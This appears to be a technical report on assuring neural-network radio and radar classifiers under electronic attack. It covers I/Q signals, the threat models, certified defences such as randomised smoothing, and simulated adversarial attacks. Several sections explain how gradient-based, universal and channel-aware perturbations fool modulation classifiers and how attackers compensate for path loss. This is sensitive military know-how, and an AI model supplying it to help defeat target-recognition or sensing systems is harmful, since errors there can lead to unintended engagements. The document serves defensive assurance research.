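# Reliability of Learned Systems in Adversarial Electromagnetic Environments

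## What learned systems do in the radio spectrum, and what it means to assure them

Electronic warfare is the contest between armed forces over the use of the radio spectrum. Each side transmits to communicate, navigate and find targets by radar, while listening to the other's transmissions and trying to disrupt its use of the same frequencies. Much of this depends on classifying signals, such as identifying the type of transmission or the radio that sent it, telling whether an echo came from a tank or a truck, and detecting jamming. Engineers used to write the classification rules by hand, using signal features chosen by specialists. In the past decade, many have instead trained neural networks on large sets of labelled signals, and the networks learn the features during training. *The RFML Ecosystem* (Wong, Clark and colleagues, 2020), a survey of this work, lists jamming, protection against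 jamming, eavesdropping, locating transmitters and demodulating an adversary's messages among the military uses of such sensing. It also reports that modulation classifiers of this kind already run in real products.

These models are hard to vouch for because an opponent supplies part of their input.

### From radio wave to numbers

A radio wave reaches the antenna as a fast oscillating voltage. Much slower changes in the oscillation's strength (its amplitude) and timing (its phase) carry the information. In the simplest receiver design, the circuit multiplies the incoming voltage by each of two reference oscillations at the same frequency, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other, and filters out the fast-varying part of each product. This leaves two slowly varying voltages, the in-phase component (I) and the quadrature component (Q). A converter measures both at regular intervals, often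 millions of times a second, and each pair of measurements is one I/Q sample.

The pair can be plotted as a point on a plane. The distance from the centre is the amplitude and the angle is the phase, so the sample (3, 4) has an amplitude of 5 and a phase of about 53 degrees. A transmitter sends data by moving the point. Binary phase-shift keying puts it on one side of the centre for a 0 and on the opposite side for a 1. A scheme with sixteen positions carries four bits at each step, but the positions lie closer together, so noise can more easily cause a receiver to mistake one for another.

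A classifier typically takes a short run of these samples. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, studied a network that took 128 I values and 128 Q values as input. These values always contain more than the signal itself. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition*, model the received signal as the transmitted signal altered by several nuisance effects, plus noise. For communications, these effects include reflections along the path and small timing and frequency errors. For radar, they also include the target's motion, the way the target scatters the wave, and clutter, meaning echoes from everything else in view.

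The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the signal's power divided by the noise power at the receiver. Engineers state it in decibels (dB), which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so 0 dB means equal power, 3 dB about double, 10 dB ten times, and 20 dB a hundred times. The perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR), which Sadeghi and Larsson proposed, is the same ratio for a signal that an attacker adds. Suppose the wanted signal arrives with an SNR of 20 dB, and the attacker's signal arrives with a hundredth of the wanted signal's power, or −20 dB relative to it. Adding the two figures gives a PNR of 0 dB, which means the attacker's signal is as strong as the noise.

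Sadeghi and Larsson treat a perturbation as nearly imperceptible when its power is at or below the noise power, meaning a perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) of 0 dB or less. *Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Antennas Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classifiers* (2020) notes that as the PNR rises, the perturbation stands out more from the noise and the receiver becomes more likely to detect it. However, the 0 dB threshold is a convention about power and doesn't guarantee concealment. Satellite-navigation receivers, for example, routinely recover signals weaker than the noise because they know which pattern to look for.

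### The tasks, and what a mistake costs

Modulation is the scheme by which a wave carries information, and automatic modulation classification identifies that scheme from the received samples. A cooperating receiver already knows the scheme, but an eavesdropper does not. *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (Flowers, Buehrer and Headley, 2019) describes classification as a preliminary step before the eavesdropper demodulates the signal and extracts its contents. Spectrum-sharing radios also use classification to decide whether a licensed user occupies a channel. In radar, Huang and colleagues note, it helps to identify interference and to estimate a target's range and speed. A mistake usually means losing information. For example, an eavesdropper may apply the wrong demodulator and get unreadable output, or lose track of a transmitter. It can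 try again if the transmitter stays on the air.

RF fingerprinting identifies individual transmitters, even those from the same production line. *From Identification to Discovery* (2026) gives the standard model, y = h ∗ Fᵢ(s) + n, where s is the intended signal and n is noise. Fᵢ is the fingerprint, the distortion that transmitter i's hardware adds through imperfections such as a slightly off-frequency oscillator, mismatched I and Q branches, or a nonlinear amplifier. The operation ∗ combines the distorted signal with h, the effect of the path. The model leaves out the receiver's own imperfections, so *On a General Theoretical Framework for Radio Frequency Fingerprint-Based Authentication* (2026) treats reception as a separate stage. Wong and colleagues observe that military transmitters are often harder to fingerprint than cheap consumer devices, because better hardware distorts less. An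 identification error can admit an impostor to a network, shut out a friendly radio, or, where analysts use fingerprints to track military units, place a unit in the wrong location.

Radar target recognition assigns a radar echo to a type of object. The most studied form uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR). *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) explains that SAR collects echoes from different angles and computes an image from their strength and timing. The usual benchmark is MSTAR, a set of radar images of military vehicles that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the defence research agency DARPA produced in the 1990s. Of all these tasks, this is the one where a wrong label can lead most directly to killing the wrong people. The worst outcome is an "unintended engagement", which the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy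 in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. Other errors matter too, because a missed launcher can still fire and a munition used on a decoy is wasted.

Jamming recognition identifies the kind of interference affecting a radar or radio so that the operator or the machine can choose a remedy. Real jammers may use several kinds at once. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) notes that most published methods either identify only the jamming or remove it before a separate target classifier runs. An error in the first step then carries into the next. If a radar misclassifies false echoes as plain noise, it may change frequency and continue tracking aircraft that do not exist.

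The last task is choosing a frequency, waveform or other countermeasure, so the model acts instead of labelling. *A Unified Anti-Jamming Design in Complex Environments Based on Cross-Modal Fusion* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines this task with the previous one. A network first recognises the jamming, and a reinforcement-learning program, which improves by trial and reward, then selects the radar's next waveform. Against noise jamming, the program earned 30 points when its signal avoided the jammer's band, a score based on signal quality when the two partly overlapped, and −100 when the jammer covered its whole band. These scores reasonably reflect the effect of the jamming, since a radar whose whole band is covered is briefly blind. However, the program learns to maximise whatever reward its designers choose. The jammer in this study switched between types on fixed or random schedules,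 not in response to the radar's behaviour.

### Four ways to go wrong

Ordinary noise is random, comes from the receiver's own electronics and its surroundings, and is present even in peacetime. As the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) falls, different signals look increasingly alike in the samples until no classifier, learned or not, can separate them. Transmitting more power or observing for longer helps.

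Conventional jamming is deliberate, and it also works on receivers with no learned component. Wang and colleagues divide it into suppression and deception. In suppression, the jammer transmits noise over the frequencies in use to mask the real echo. Concentrating the noise on one frequency makes it stronger there, while spreading it covers a receiver that changes frequency but makes the noise weaker at each frequency. In deception, the jammer records the radar's pulse, usually in a digital radio frequency memory, and sends it back late. A radar calculates distance from the echo's delay, so each extra microsecond moves the apparent target 150 metres further out. Shifting the pulse's frequency fakes a speed, and sending many copies at once creates false targets that can hide the real one.

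Distribution shift is any difference between the signals a model trained on and those it receives in use, and it can happen without an adversary. Wong and colleagues say it usually arises because the training environment is pristine compared with the real world. Most datasets in their survey were simulations. A new receiver or landscape can be enough to cause a shift, and *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists changes in the radar's viewing angle, the vehicle's configuration and the sensor's settings as conditions under which models often do worse.

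Models suffer from such changes partly because training rewards any pattern that separates the examples, relevant or not. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) notes that researchers showed some twenty years ago that several methods scored well on MSTAR by exploiting the ground around the vehicles, which the training and test images share. Deep networks now score about 99% under MSTAR's standard conditions. *What Does an RF Fingerprint Identify?* (2026) discusses a similar concern about identifying transmitters, that a high score may depend on traces of the receiver that made the recording. An opponent can also cause a shift on purpose, without knowing anything about the model, by using a waveform or vehicle fitting that nobody has recorded.

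An adversarial perturbation is a small added signal that an attacker computes against the model. *On the benefits of robust models in modulation recognition* (2021) states that it must be too small to change the true label. If a transmission is altered so heavily that it becomes another modulation, a classifier that reports the change is right. In image recognition, the perturbation should be invisible to the human eye. Flowers and colleagues argue that in radio it should be judged by the bit error rate, the share of bits that the intended receiver gets wrong. A sender gains little by hiding from an eavesdropper if the intended receiver can't read the message either.

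Any added power does some harm, so careful studies compare a small perturbation with random noise of equal power. In the earlier example, the signal has 100 units of power and the noise has 1. Adding 1 unit of plain noise doubles the unwanted power and lowers the SNR from 20 dB to 17 dB, which should do little harm to a classifier that works at 17 dB. If 1 unit of computed perturbation makes the same classifier fail, the extra damage must come from the pattern, which puts the power where the model's output is most sensitive. In one simulation by Flowers and colleagues, plain noise needed about 8 dB more power, roughly six times as much, to do the same harm. *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022) adds a second control, the same perturbation with its values shuffled into random order, which keeps the power but removes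 the pattern.

If a perturbation does no better than noise of equal power, the attacker could have used an ordinary jammer. The result then reflects signal strength and is not evidence of a weakness specific to the learned model.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker must know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model fully, including its learned parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks those parameters, but definitions vary beyond that. Sadeghi and Larsson define black-box as having no knowledge, or limited knowledge, of the classifier. Flowers and colleagues use the term for an attacker who lacks the network's design and parameters but has the entire training set. They also describe a much more limited attacker, who can only submit inputs or watch how a radio reacts. The difference matters for military systems, because an opponent can watch a jammer react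 from across a front line but probably needs a spy, a leak, or a developer who relied on public data to get the training set.

An operator can rarely tell from a single wrong answer which of the four causes produced it, and more than one may have contributed, though the remedies differ. Extra transmitted power overcomes noise and some jamming, and new recordings can repair a shift, but neither reliably removes a weakness that an attacker can recompute.

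### What assurance asks for

A system's behaviour is assured when there is enough evidence for a responsible authority to rely on it under stated conditions. In electronic warfare, the conditions are the difficult part. Directive 3000.09 requires testing, training and doctrine together to give "sufficient confidence" that weapons with autonomous functions work as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. The directive covers guided munitions that can select targets but not unarmed platforms, so it applies to a target recogniser in a missile but not to a modulation classifier in an unarmed listening post. Its standard is still a good statement of what anyone relying on either system would want to know.

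Assurance is hardest when the opponent is adaptive. Even a large test set measures only how often a model is right on signals like those in the set. An adaptive opponent watches what the system does and looks for signals it gets wrong, so the system faces the errors that its average accuracy hides. Testing against a library of known jammers is not enough either, because the opponent may build a new one after seeing the old ones fail.

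The phrase "realistic and practicable" limits the countermeasures that assurance must cover. Many published attacks add the perturbation in software, to the classifier's input. Flowers and colleagues call such tests very useful for finding the worst case but less realistic, because they assume the attacker has already broken into the receiver's signal processing. Someone therefore has to decide which countermeasures to count, and that decision goes out of date. For example, an opponent who captures a receiver can prepare at leisure a white-box attack that was previously only a laboratory exercise.

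The Department of Defense also lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of "failure", so an error that the enemy provoked counts against the system. It states that minimising failures does not mean never engaging targets, so a model cannot achieve reliability by declining every hard case.

Several kinds of evidence bear on such a claim. A mathematical proof can cover every perturbation up to a stated power, but only for the model and kind of attack it assumes. A successful simulated attack establishes a weakness under the simulation's assumptions, but a failed one establishes much less because a better attacker might have succeeded. Transmission between real radios can show whether an attack still works after the effects of the signal path and hardware, though these tests generally use a few devices in one place. Tests of a defence are about as good as the attackers the testers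 thought to include. Data from a different receiver or site can measure how far accuracy drops under that change but gives only a hint about others. Contests between learning programs can show how each side's adaptation alters the other's results within the rules of the simulated game. Reports from war involve the real opponent, but outsiders seldom learn what the equipment did or why, and both sides have reasons to slant their accounts. Official trials can test the actual system against people playing the enemy, for as many days and in as many conditions as the budget and test range allow.

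## What theory can guarantee about a classifier under attack

### The attacker's problem and the designer's

Theoretical work on these attacks begins with an equation for the signal that arrives at the receiver. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, write it as

r = Hₜx + Hₐδ + n

x is the block of samples that the legitimate transmitter sends (128 complex numbers in the experiments by Kim and colleagues), δ is the attacker's transmission, n is the receiver's noise, and r is the block that the classifier must label. Hₜ holds one complex number per sample, which scales the sample and shifts its phase on the way from the transmitter, and Hₐ does the same on the way from the attacker. The attacker's energy, ‖δ‖², is the sum of the squared magnitudes of its samples and must stay within a limit. Kim and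 colleagues also assume that δ arrives exactly in step with x, which favours the attacker.

Only the product e = Hₐδ reaches the classifier, so an attacker who has computed a damaging e still needs to know the path to work out which δ will produce it. If the path turns the phase by an unexpected 60 degrees, the damage falls by about half. At 90 degrees the damage is close to zero, and at 180 degrees the perturbation pushes the classifier towards the right answer. In simulation, Kim and colleagues found that attacks designed without regard to the path failed.

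Training sets a classifier's parameters θ by lowering a loss, L(θ, r, y), a number that grows as the output for block r moves away from the true label y. The attacker wants to raise it. Write r₀ for the block without the attack and ε for the largest received perturbation that the budget allows. The attacker's problem is then

max over ‖e‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, r₀ + e, y)

and the designer's problem is to choose the θ that makes this worst case as small as possible, averaged (E) over signals:

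min over θ of E[ max over ‖e‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, r₀ + e, y) ]

With ε set to zero, this is ordinary training. The difficulty is the inner maximum, which designers can only approximate by running the best attack they have. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial for signal-processing engineers, the designer therefore minimises a lower bound on the true worst case. This procedure, called adversarial training, can make a classifier much harder to fool, but it gives no guarantee, because a better search might find a worse perturbation.

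### Why average accuracy misses the worst case

Close to r₀, the loss is nearly a straight-line function of the perturbation:

L(θ, r₀ + e, y) ≈ L(θ, r₀, y) + e · g

The gradient g lists how fast the loss rises with each of the 256 real numbers in the block (128 I values and 128 Q values). The fast gradient method uses the perturbation of length ε that points along g, because it raises the linear approximation of the loss most, by ε‖g‖. If the limit applies to each value separately instead of to total power, the best perturbation moves every value by the full allowance in the direction of its gradient's sign. *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic, 2026) gives this sign version for the I and Q channels. Since the linear approximation is accurate only near the original signal, a stronger variant, projected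 gradient descent, takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time and pulling the result back inside the limit.

Random noise of the same length rarely lines up with g. In 256 dimensions its typical effect on the straight-line term is ε‖g‖/16, so noise would need 16 times the amplitude, or 24 dB more power, to match the computed perturbation. Real networks are nonlinear, and the gap that Flowers and colleagues measured in one simulation was only about 8 dB. The straight-line estimate helps explain why the gap exists but does not reliably predict its size.

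A classifier with high average accuracy can still fail under a small, deliberately chosen perturbation. Consider a hypothetical classifier that computes a fixed weighted sum of 256 input values and answers according to its sign. If the signal sits four standard deviations of noise from the decision boundary, the classifier errs about 3 times in 100,000 under ordinary noise. Adding random noise with a seventh of the existing noise power raises the error rate to about 9 in 100,000. A perturbation with the same power as the added noise, a PNR of −8.5 dB, causes errors about 98% of the time if it is aligned with the weights to push the sum toward the wrong sign.

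For this straight-line classifier, an engineer could calculate the distance to the boundary from the error rate under noise. That doesn't work for a neural network, because its boundary can bend very close to a signal in a few directions that random noise almost never takes. Two networks with identical test accuracy can therefore have very different worst cases.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing restores the link between noise and distance by replacing the network's single output with a vote among its classifications of noisy copies of each received block. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the tightest version of the guarantee.

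1. Add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the block, and repeat to make a small batch of noisy copies (100 in their experiments).
2. Run the base classifier on the copies and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
3. Make a much larger batch (they used 100,000) and count how often the candidate comes up.
4. From that count, compute a lower confidence limit p on the true probability that the base classifier gives the candidate label under this noise.
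5. If p is above one half, return the label with the certified radius R = σ Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a bell curve's area lies. It is 0 for p = 0.5, about 1.28 for p = 0.9 and about 2.33 for p = 0.99. No perturbation shorter than R can change the label that wins the vote, whatever method the attacker uses.

The proof finds the base classifier that would be worst for the defender, who knows only that the candidate label wins a share p of the noisy copies around r. Adding a perturbation e shifts all the copies by e. Of all the classifiers that fit the known share, the one that loses the most votes from this shift has a flat boundary at right angles to e, much like the made-up classifier above. Its candidate label keeps a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖e‖/σ) of the votes, which stays above one half exactly when ‖e‖ is less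 than σ Φ⁻¹(p). Under any other classifier that fits p, the label keeps at least that share. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone.

The theorem assumes nothing about the base network's internals, so it scales to large networks. But the guarantee applies to the vote, not to the base network alone, and it holds with a stated confidence, usually 99.9% for each certificate. At that confidence, a receiver that certified a million blocks a day could issue up to about a thousand unsound certificates daily.

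### How far the radius reaches

A block of 128 complex samples with unit power has a total energy of 128. Smoothing noise at an SNR of 10 dB has a power of 0.1 per complex sample, split equally between I and Q, so each real value has a noise variance of 0.05 and σ = √0.05 ≈ 0.224. If the candidate label has probability p = 0.99 under this noise, then R = 0.224 × 2.33 ≈ 0.52.

The largest certified perturbation has energy R² ≈ 0.27. The smoothing noise has an average energy of 128 × 0.1 = 12.8, about 47 times as much, so the certificate covers only perturbations at least about 17 dB weaker than the noise and 27 dB weaker than the signal.

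| Smoothing noise | p | Radius R | Certified power relative to signal | Relative to smoothing noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.224 (10 dB SNR) | 0.90 | 0.29 | −31.9 dB | −21.9 dB |
| σ = 0.224 | 0.99 | 0.52 | −26.7 dB | −16.7 dB |
| σ = 0.224 | 0.999 | 0.69 | −24.3 dB | −14.3 dB |
| σ = 0.224 | 0.99993 | 0.85 | −22.5 dB | −12.5 dB |
| σ = 0.447 (4 dB SNR) | 0.99 | 1.04 | −20.7 dB | −16.7 dB |
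| σ = 0.447 | 0.88 | 0.53 | −26.7 dB | −22.7 dB |

Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 requires a tenfold cut in the base classifier's errors under noise but gains only about 2.5 dB. The number of copies also limits the guarantee. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower confidence limit on p at 99.9% confidence is only about 0.99993, as shown in the fourth row. Certifying a perturbation as strong as the smoothing noise would require a p so close to 1 that the vote would need around 10⁵⁸ copies.

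Raising σ is more effective, since R grows in proportion to σ if p stays the same. But the base classifier then has to label much noisier copies, which can lower p. Doubling σ in the example drops the smoothing SNR to 4 dB, and the radius shrinks unless p stays above about 0.88.

These guarantees depend on noise that the defender adds to the receiver's own. If the signal arrives at an SNR of 20 dB, the receiver's noise has an energy of only 1.28, and the 0.52 radius reaches a PNR of about −7 dB. To cover a PNR of 0 dB, which Sadeghi and Larsson treat as nearly imperceptible, the classifier would have to give the same label to 99% of noisy copies at an SNR of about 3 dB. That may be feasible for simple modulations. If the signal arrives at 10 dB, the required SNR falls to about −7 dB, which is probably too low to distinguish similar modulations using 128 samples.

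Larger inputs make the ratio worse at a fixed p, because the noise energy grows with the number of values and R does not. However, Cohen and colleagues show for images that a larger input can also tolerate more noise before its content disappears. In radio, the equivalent of a larger image is a longer observation, which helps only if the classifier uses the extra samples.

### Certificates for radio and radar models

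Kim and colleagues applied smoothing to modulation classification. They trained a network on noisy copies of each signal, with σ = 0.001 in the dataset's own amplitude units, and then counted its labels for 20 noisy copies of each perturbed signal. In one case, the attack had made a 64-point signal look like a 16-point one. The network labelled 14 of the 20 copies correctly, which was too few at 95% confidence, so the classifier abstained. In another case, all 20 copies got the right label. The paper presents this as certified defence but reports no radius. The formula gives an R of about 1.1σ for 20 unanimous labels at 95% confidence, which corresponds to a perturbation 23 dB weaker than the smoothing noise.

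*Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests randomized smoothing with an added low-pass filter on RML2016.10a, a public simulated set of 11 modulations that Kim and colleagues also used. It uses 10,000 noisy copies per signal and 99.9% confidence. The filter is useful because the clean signals concentrate at low frequencies, while computed perturbations spread widely. If the filter comes after the smoothing noise, the theorem applies unchanged, since the filter and network together form a base classifier. The filter can then remove much of the added noise, so the copies agree more often and p rises. If the filter comes first, the designer divides the certified radius by the most the filter can amplify any input. The filter reduced the power of one modulation, single-sideband AM, by 9.8 dB and that of the perturbation by only 3.0 dB.

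The best σ they found was again 0.001. With 10,000 copies, the largest possible certified radius is 3.2σ, or 0.0032, which is smaller than the 0.005 size of the attacks they describe as small. Their defence was much more accurate under those attacks than an undefended network, but this is an experimental result, not a certified one.

Added noise can sharply reduce a classifier's accuracy on radar images. In *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*, Brignac, Tian and colleagues (2026) smoothed a pretrained classifier and tested it on a 500-image subset of MSTAR. It labelled 99.45% of clean images correctly with σ = 0.002, but only 28.91% with σ = 0.01. Cohen and colleagues train their base classifiers on noisy examples to avoid this kind of loss, so a classifier trained that way might do better. With σ = 0.002, an attack that changed each pixel by 0.002,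 about as strong as the smoothing noise, reduced accuracy to 18.54%, compared with 18.18% without a defence. This is consistent with the theory, because for an image of 128 × 128 pixels, or 16,384 values, a certificate at p = 0.99 would cover only attacks at least 35 dB weaker than the smoothing noise. Brignac and colleagues propose voting instead over synthetic views of the target from other angles. This kept accuracy high under their attacks, but they give no certified radius and leave attackers who know the defence to future work.

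Other proofs use a network's Lipschitz constant instead of random noise. If the constant is L, moving the input by some distance moves the scores by at most L times that distance. If the top two scores differ by a margin M, no perturbation shorter than M/(L√2) can swap them. With L = 1 and scores of 3.0 and 2.3, this certified radius is about 0.49. Computing it takes one run of the network, while smoothing takes thousands, which matters for a receiver that has to answer at once. The guarantee also isn't probabilistic. However, ordinary training produces networks whose known bounds on L are too large to be useful, so designers have to constrain every layer and train for wide margins. Brau and colleagues add that the attention layers in transformers have no such constant unless designers modify them, and they know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

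*A Speculative GLRT-Backed Approach for Robust Deep Learning-Based Array Processing* (Wang and Sahay, 2025) covers a receiver that uses differences between its antennas to detect a signal and find its direction. A neural network answers first, and a classical statistical test then checks the answer and overrides it if the two disagree. The test uses the covariance, a table of how the antennas' signals vary together. Wang and Sahay prove that a perturbation of size ε changes the covariance by at most C₁ε + C₂ε². If the perturbation has a tenth of the received block's amplitude, the change can be as much as 21% of the covariance's size (2 × 0.1 + 0.1²). They conclude that such an attacker cannot corrupt the final decision, but the theorem doesn't prove this, because a bounded change in the covariance can still change the result of a test that was already close to its threshold. They don't certify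 any perturbation size below which the decision holds.

Formal verification treats the network and the allowed perturbations as constraints and uses a solver to search for a violation of a given property. If none exists, the property is proved. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise*, applied this method to a radio link in which one network compresses an image into a few numbers for transmission, another reconstructs the image and a third labels it. They proved 263 of 600 properties and found working attacks against 291. Size was the main obstacle. With 16 transmitted numbers their better solver proved 150 of 300 properties, with 32 it proved 13, and with 64 it proved one, mostly because it ran out of time. Giving the attacker more power also reduced the number proved, from 81 of 300 to 35 over a 10 dB range.

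These proofs cover only the perturbations that one trained attack generator could produce, plus some margin, not everything an attacker could send at that power. They also assume that channel noise never exceeds three standard deviations in any transmitted number. With 64 numbers per transmission, roughly one transmission in six would break that assumption by chance.

### What lies outside a certificate

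A certified answer can still be wrong. As Brau and colleagues stress, if the network confidently mistakes a truck for a launcher, the certificate guarantees only that it will make the same mistake throughout the neighbourhood. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test signals that a classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. Like ordinary accuracy, this figure depends on the test set.

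Distance also matters, because the limit applies to received power and the attacker can move. In free space, received power rises 6 dB each time the attacker halves the distance. An attacker 70 kilometres away whose perturbation arrives 17 dB below the noise will match the noise at about 10 kilometres with the same transmitter. Once the perturbation exceeds the radius, the theorem no longer applies, and the classifier may hold up or fail at once.

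Signals that are new rather than perturbed fall far outside the certified region. Two unrelated signals of 128 unit-power samples lie about 16 units apart, some thirty times the radius in the worked example, so a certificate around a recorded waveform doesn't cover one that the opponent introduces next month. Harmless changes can also take a signal outside the region. Rotating the phase of the whole block by 2.6 degrees moves it by 0.52 units, although the modulation is the same and radio paths routinely rotate phases by arbitrary angles. A classifier may well cope with the rotation, but this has to be tested, since the certificate around the unrotated block doesn't cover it.

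An attacker can also try to make the classifier abstain. A perturbation slightly inside the radius can bring the vote close to even, and Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker could force abstentions this way at a high rate. For a jammer that waits for a label before it reacts, an abstention may be as bad as an error.

The software that issues certificates can also be wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) shows that earlier, unverified certifiers for Lipschitz-type networks were exploitably unsound in certain circumstances, and presents a replacement whose code is proved correct.

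Smoothing and Lipschitz guarantees cover only one part of a weapon system, the function that maps a block of numbers to a label. They don't cover the amplifier that a strong signal can overload, the detector that decides where a block begins, the tracker that combines many labels over time, or the rule that turns a track into an engagement. *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* (2026), a survey of neural radio links, notes that the assumptions behind these guarantees rarely hold end to end in wireless systems. It recommends certifying an operating envelope, such as a range of SNR, and using the certificate to trigger abstention or a fallback. A commander could check that envelope against conditions in the field.

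## Attacks tested in simulation on radio and radar classifiers

The certificates available for radio classifiers cover only perturbations well below the noise. To test stronger perturbations, researchers attack the classifiers and count the errors. They mostly do this in software, where they can run thousands of trials and choose exactly what the attacker knows. An attack that almost always works for an attacker who knows everything can rarely succeed once a single assumption changes.

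### RadioML and the first attacks

Most studies of modulation classifiers use the RadioML datasets. O'Shea and West published RadioML 2016.10a in 2016, having generated the signals with GNU Radio, a toolkit for building radios in software. The dataset holds 220,000 blocks of 128 I/Q samples, with 1,000 blocks for each combination of eleven modulations (eight digital and three analogue) and twenty SNRs from −20 dB to 18 dB. A later set, RadioML 2018.01A, has 24 modulations and about two million blocks of 1,024 samples. Attacks on the older set usually target VT-CNN2, a small network with two layers that slide filters along the signal and two that combine the results.

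Shared benchmarks let researchers compare attacks directly, but the attacker then uses the same data as the defender, which a real opponent could rarely do.

Sadeghi and Larsson began this line of work in 2018 by attacking VT-CNN2 with the fast gradient method. For each signal, they tried every wrong label and kept the one that needed the least power to reach. They also built a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on many signals, by computing perturbations for a batch of signals and taking the direction they had most in common. Weak perturbations caused major classification errors. Several groups soon repeated the result on the same data with other search methods.

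All of this happened at the classifier's input, which spared the attacker the journey through the air.

### Putting a radio path in the way

Kim and colleagues kept the same classifier and data but added a simulated path between the attacker and the receiver. The simulation included fading, in which reflections from many surfaces add up or cancel, randomly changing the signal's strength and phase. It also included shadowing, in which buildings and hills block part of the signal, and path loss, the steady drop in power with distance. At low power, an attack that did not account for this path had almost no effect.

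An attacker who knows the path can do more damage by sending each sample with an amplitude proportional to how well the path carries it than by cancelling out the path's effect. Suppose that the path carries one sample at full strength and another at a tenth of its amplitude, and that the classifier is equally sensitive to both. To make them arrive equal, the attacker has to send the second sample at ten times the amplitude of the first, so the second takes 99% of the energy. In a linear approximation of the loss, the proportional attack does five times as much damage for the same energy. In the simulations of Kim and colleagues, the attack that cancelled out the path did badly, while the one that favoured the samples the path carries well cut the classifier's accuracy sharply.

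Further simulations removed parts of the attacker's knowledge one at a time. Not knowing the exact signal weakened the attack only slightly. A universal perturbation built from 40 previously collected signals, by an attacker who still knew the exact path, outperformed every other attack that used partial information. At high power it even outperformed the path-cancelling attack, which was designed with knowledge of both the signal and the path. Not knowing the exact path weakened the attack much more, even when the attacker knew the signal perfectly and had the general statistics of the path.

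Because these attacks depend on the path, a perturbation designed for one receiver had no effect on a second receiver with a different path. Kim and colleagues designed one perturbation that worked on both receivers, but their attacker had to know both paths. This suggests that several separated sensors comparing their labels would be harder to fool than one, although the simulations included no more than two receivers.

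### How wrong can the attacker be about distance?

Sinha and Soysal, in *Channel Aware Adversarial Attacks are Not Robust*, tested the same attack on the same classifier and the same 11 modulations, at an SNR of 10 dB. In every test, the attacker knows the classifier's parameters and has its training data, and only its knowledge of the path varies.

When the attacker knew the path at every instant, the attack stayed effective at every distance because the attacker could raise the power to compensate for the loss. This took 4 dB at a distance of 10 in the simulation's units, 26 dB at 64 and 30 dB at 100. The other attacker knew only the typical behaviour of the fading and shadowing, so it had to prepare one perturbation from 40 randomly generated paths and send it at a fixed power. That attack did much worse, even when the distance was right.

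It got worse again when the distance was wrong. Received power falls with distance raised to the path-loss exponent, which is 2 in free space and 2.7 in this case, a value that represents a city. Suppose the attacker believes the receiver is at a distance of 10 when it is really at 20. The extra loss is

10 × 2.7 × log₁₀(20/10) ≈ 8.1 dB

A perturbation meant to arrive at a PNR of 0 dB then arrives at about −8 dB, or roughly 15% of the noise power. At a true distance of 100, the shortfall is 27 dB. If the attacker has the distance of 10 right but the true exponent is 4, the perturbation arrives 13 dB too weak. (The formula printed by Kim and colleagues applies the exponent to amplitude instead of power, which would double all these losses in decibels.) Sinha and Soysal found that when the attacker underestimated the distance or the exponent in this way, the attack failed at PNRs of 0 dB and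 below.

If the attacker sends 8 dB more to be safe and the receiver's SNR turns out to be 10 dB after all, the perturbation arrives at a PNR of 8 dB, only 2 dB weaker than the signal. An ordinary jammer would do serious damage at that strength, and the receiver would probably detect the perturbation.

For a military attacker, though, I think phase is a much bigger obstacle than distance. Armed forces routinely locate transmitters, and a 20% error in distance changes the perturbation's received power by only about 2 dB. At 3 GHz the wavelength is 10 centimetres, so a receiver that moves 2.5 centimetres towards the attacker shifts the perturbation's phase by 90 degrees, which removes most of its effect. If the target radio transmits, the attacker may be able to measure the path from its signals, because a path affects signals on the same frequency alike in both directions. This doesn't work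 against a receiver that only listens, such as one feeding a modulation classifier in a listening post.

The simulations may make the attack harder than it would be over a real path. The formulas in both papers give each of the 128 samples its own fading value. If the simulations draw those values independently, the path scrambles the pattern from one sample to the next. Real paths usually change more slowly. At a million samples a second, a block lasts 128 microseconds. In that time a vehicle moving at 30 metres a second covers about 4 millimetres, which turns the phase by about 14 degrees at 3 GHz. The pattern would then arrive nearly intact, with one unknown strength and one unknown phase rotation, and an attacker could look for patterns that work at many rotations. Sinha and Soysal show that one method of attack is fragile, but other methods may work better.

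### Learning from the classifier's answers

In the attacks described so far, the attacker had the classifier's parameters. *Generalized Wireless Adversarial Deep Learning* (Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues, 2022) covers attackers with and without them, and the evidence for the two cases is very different.

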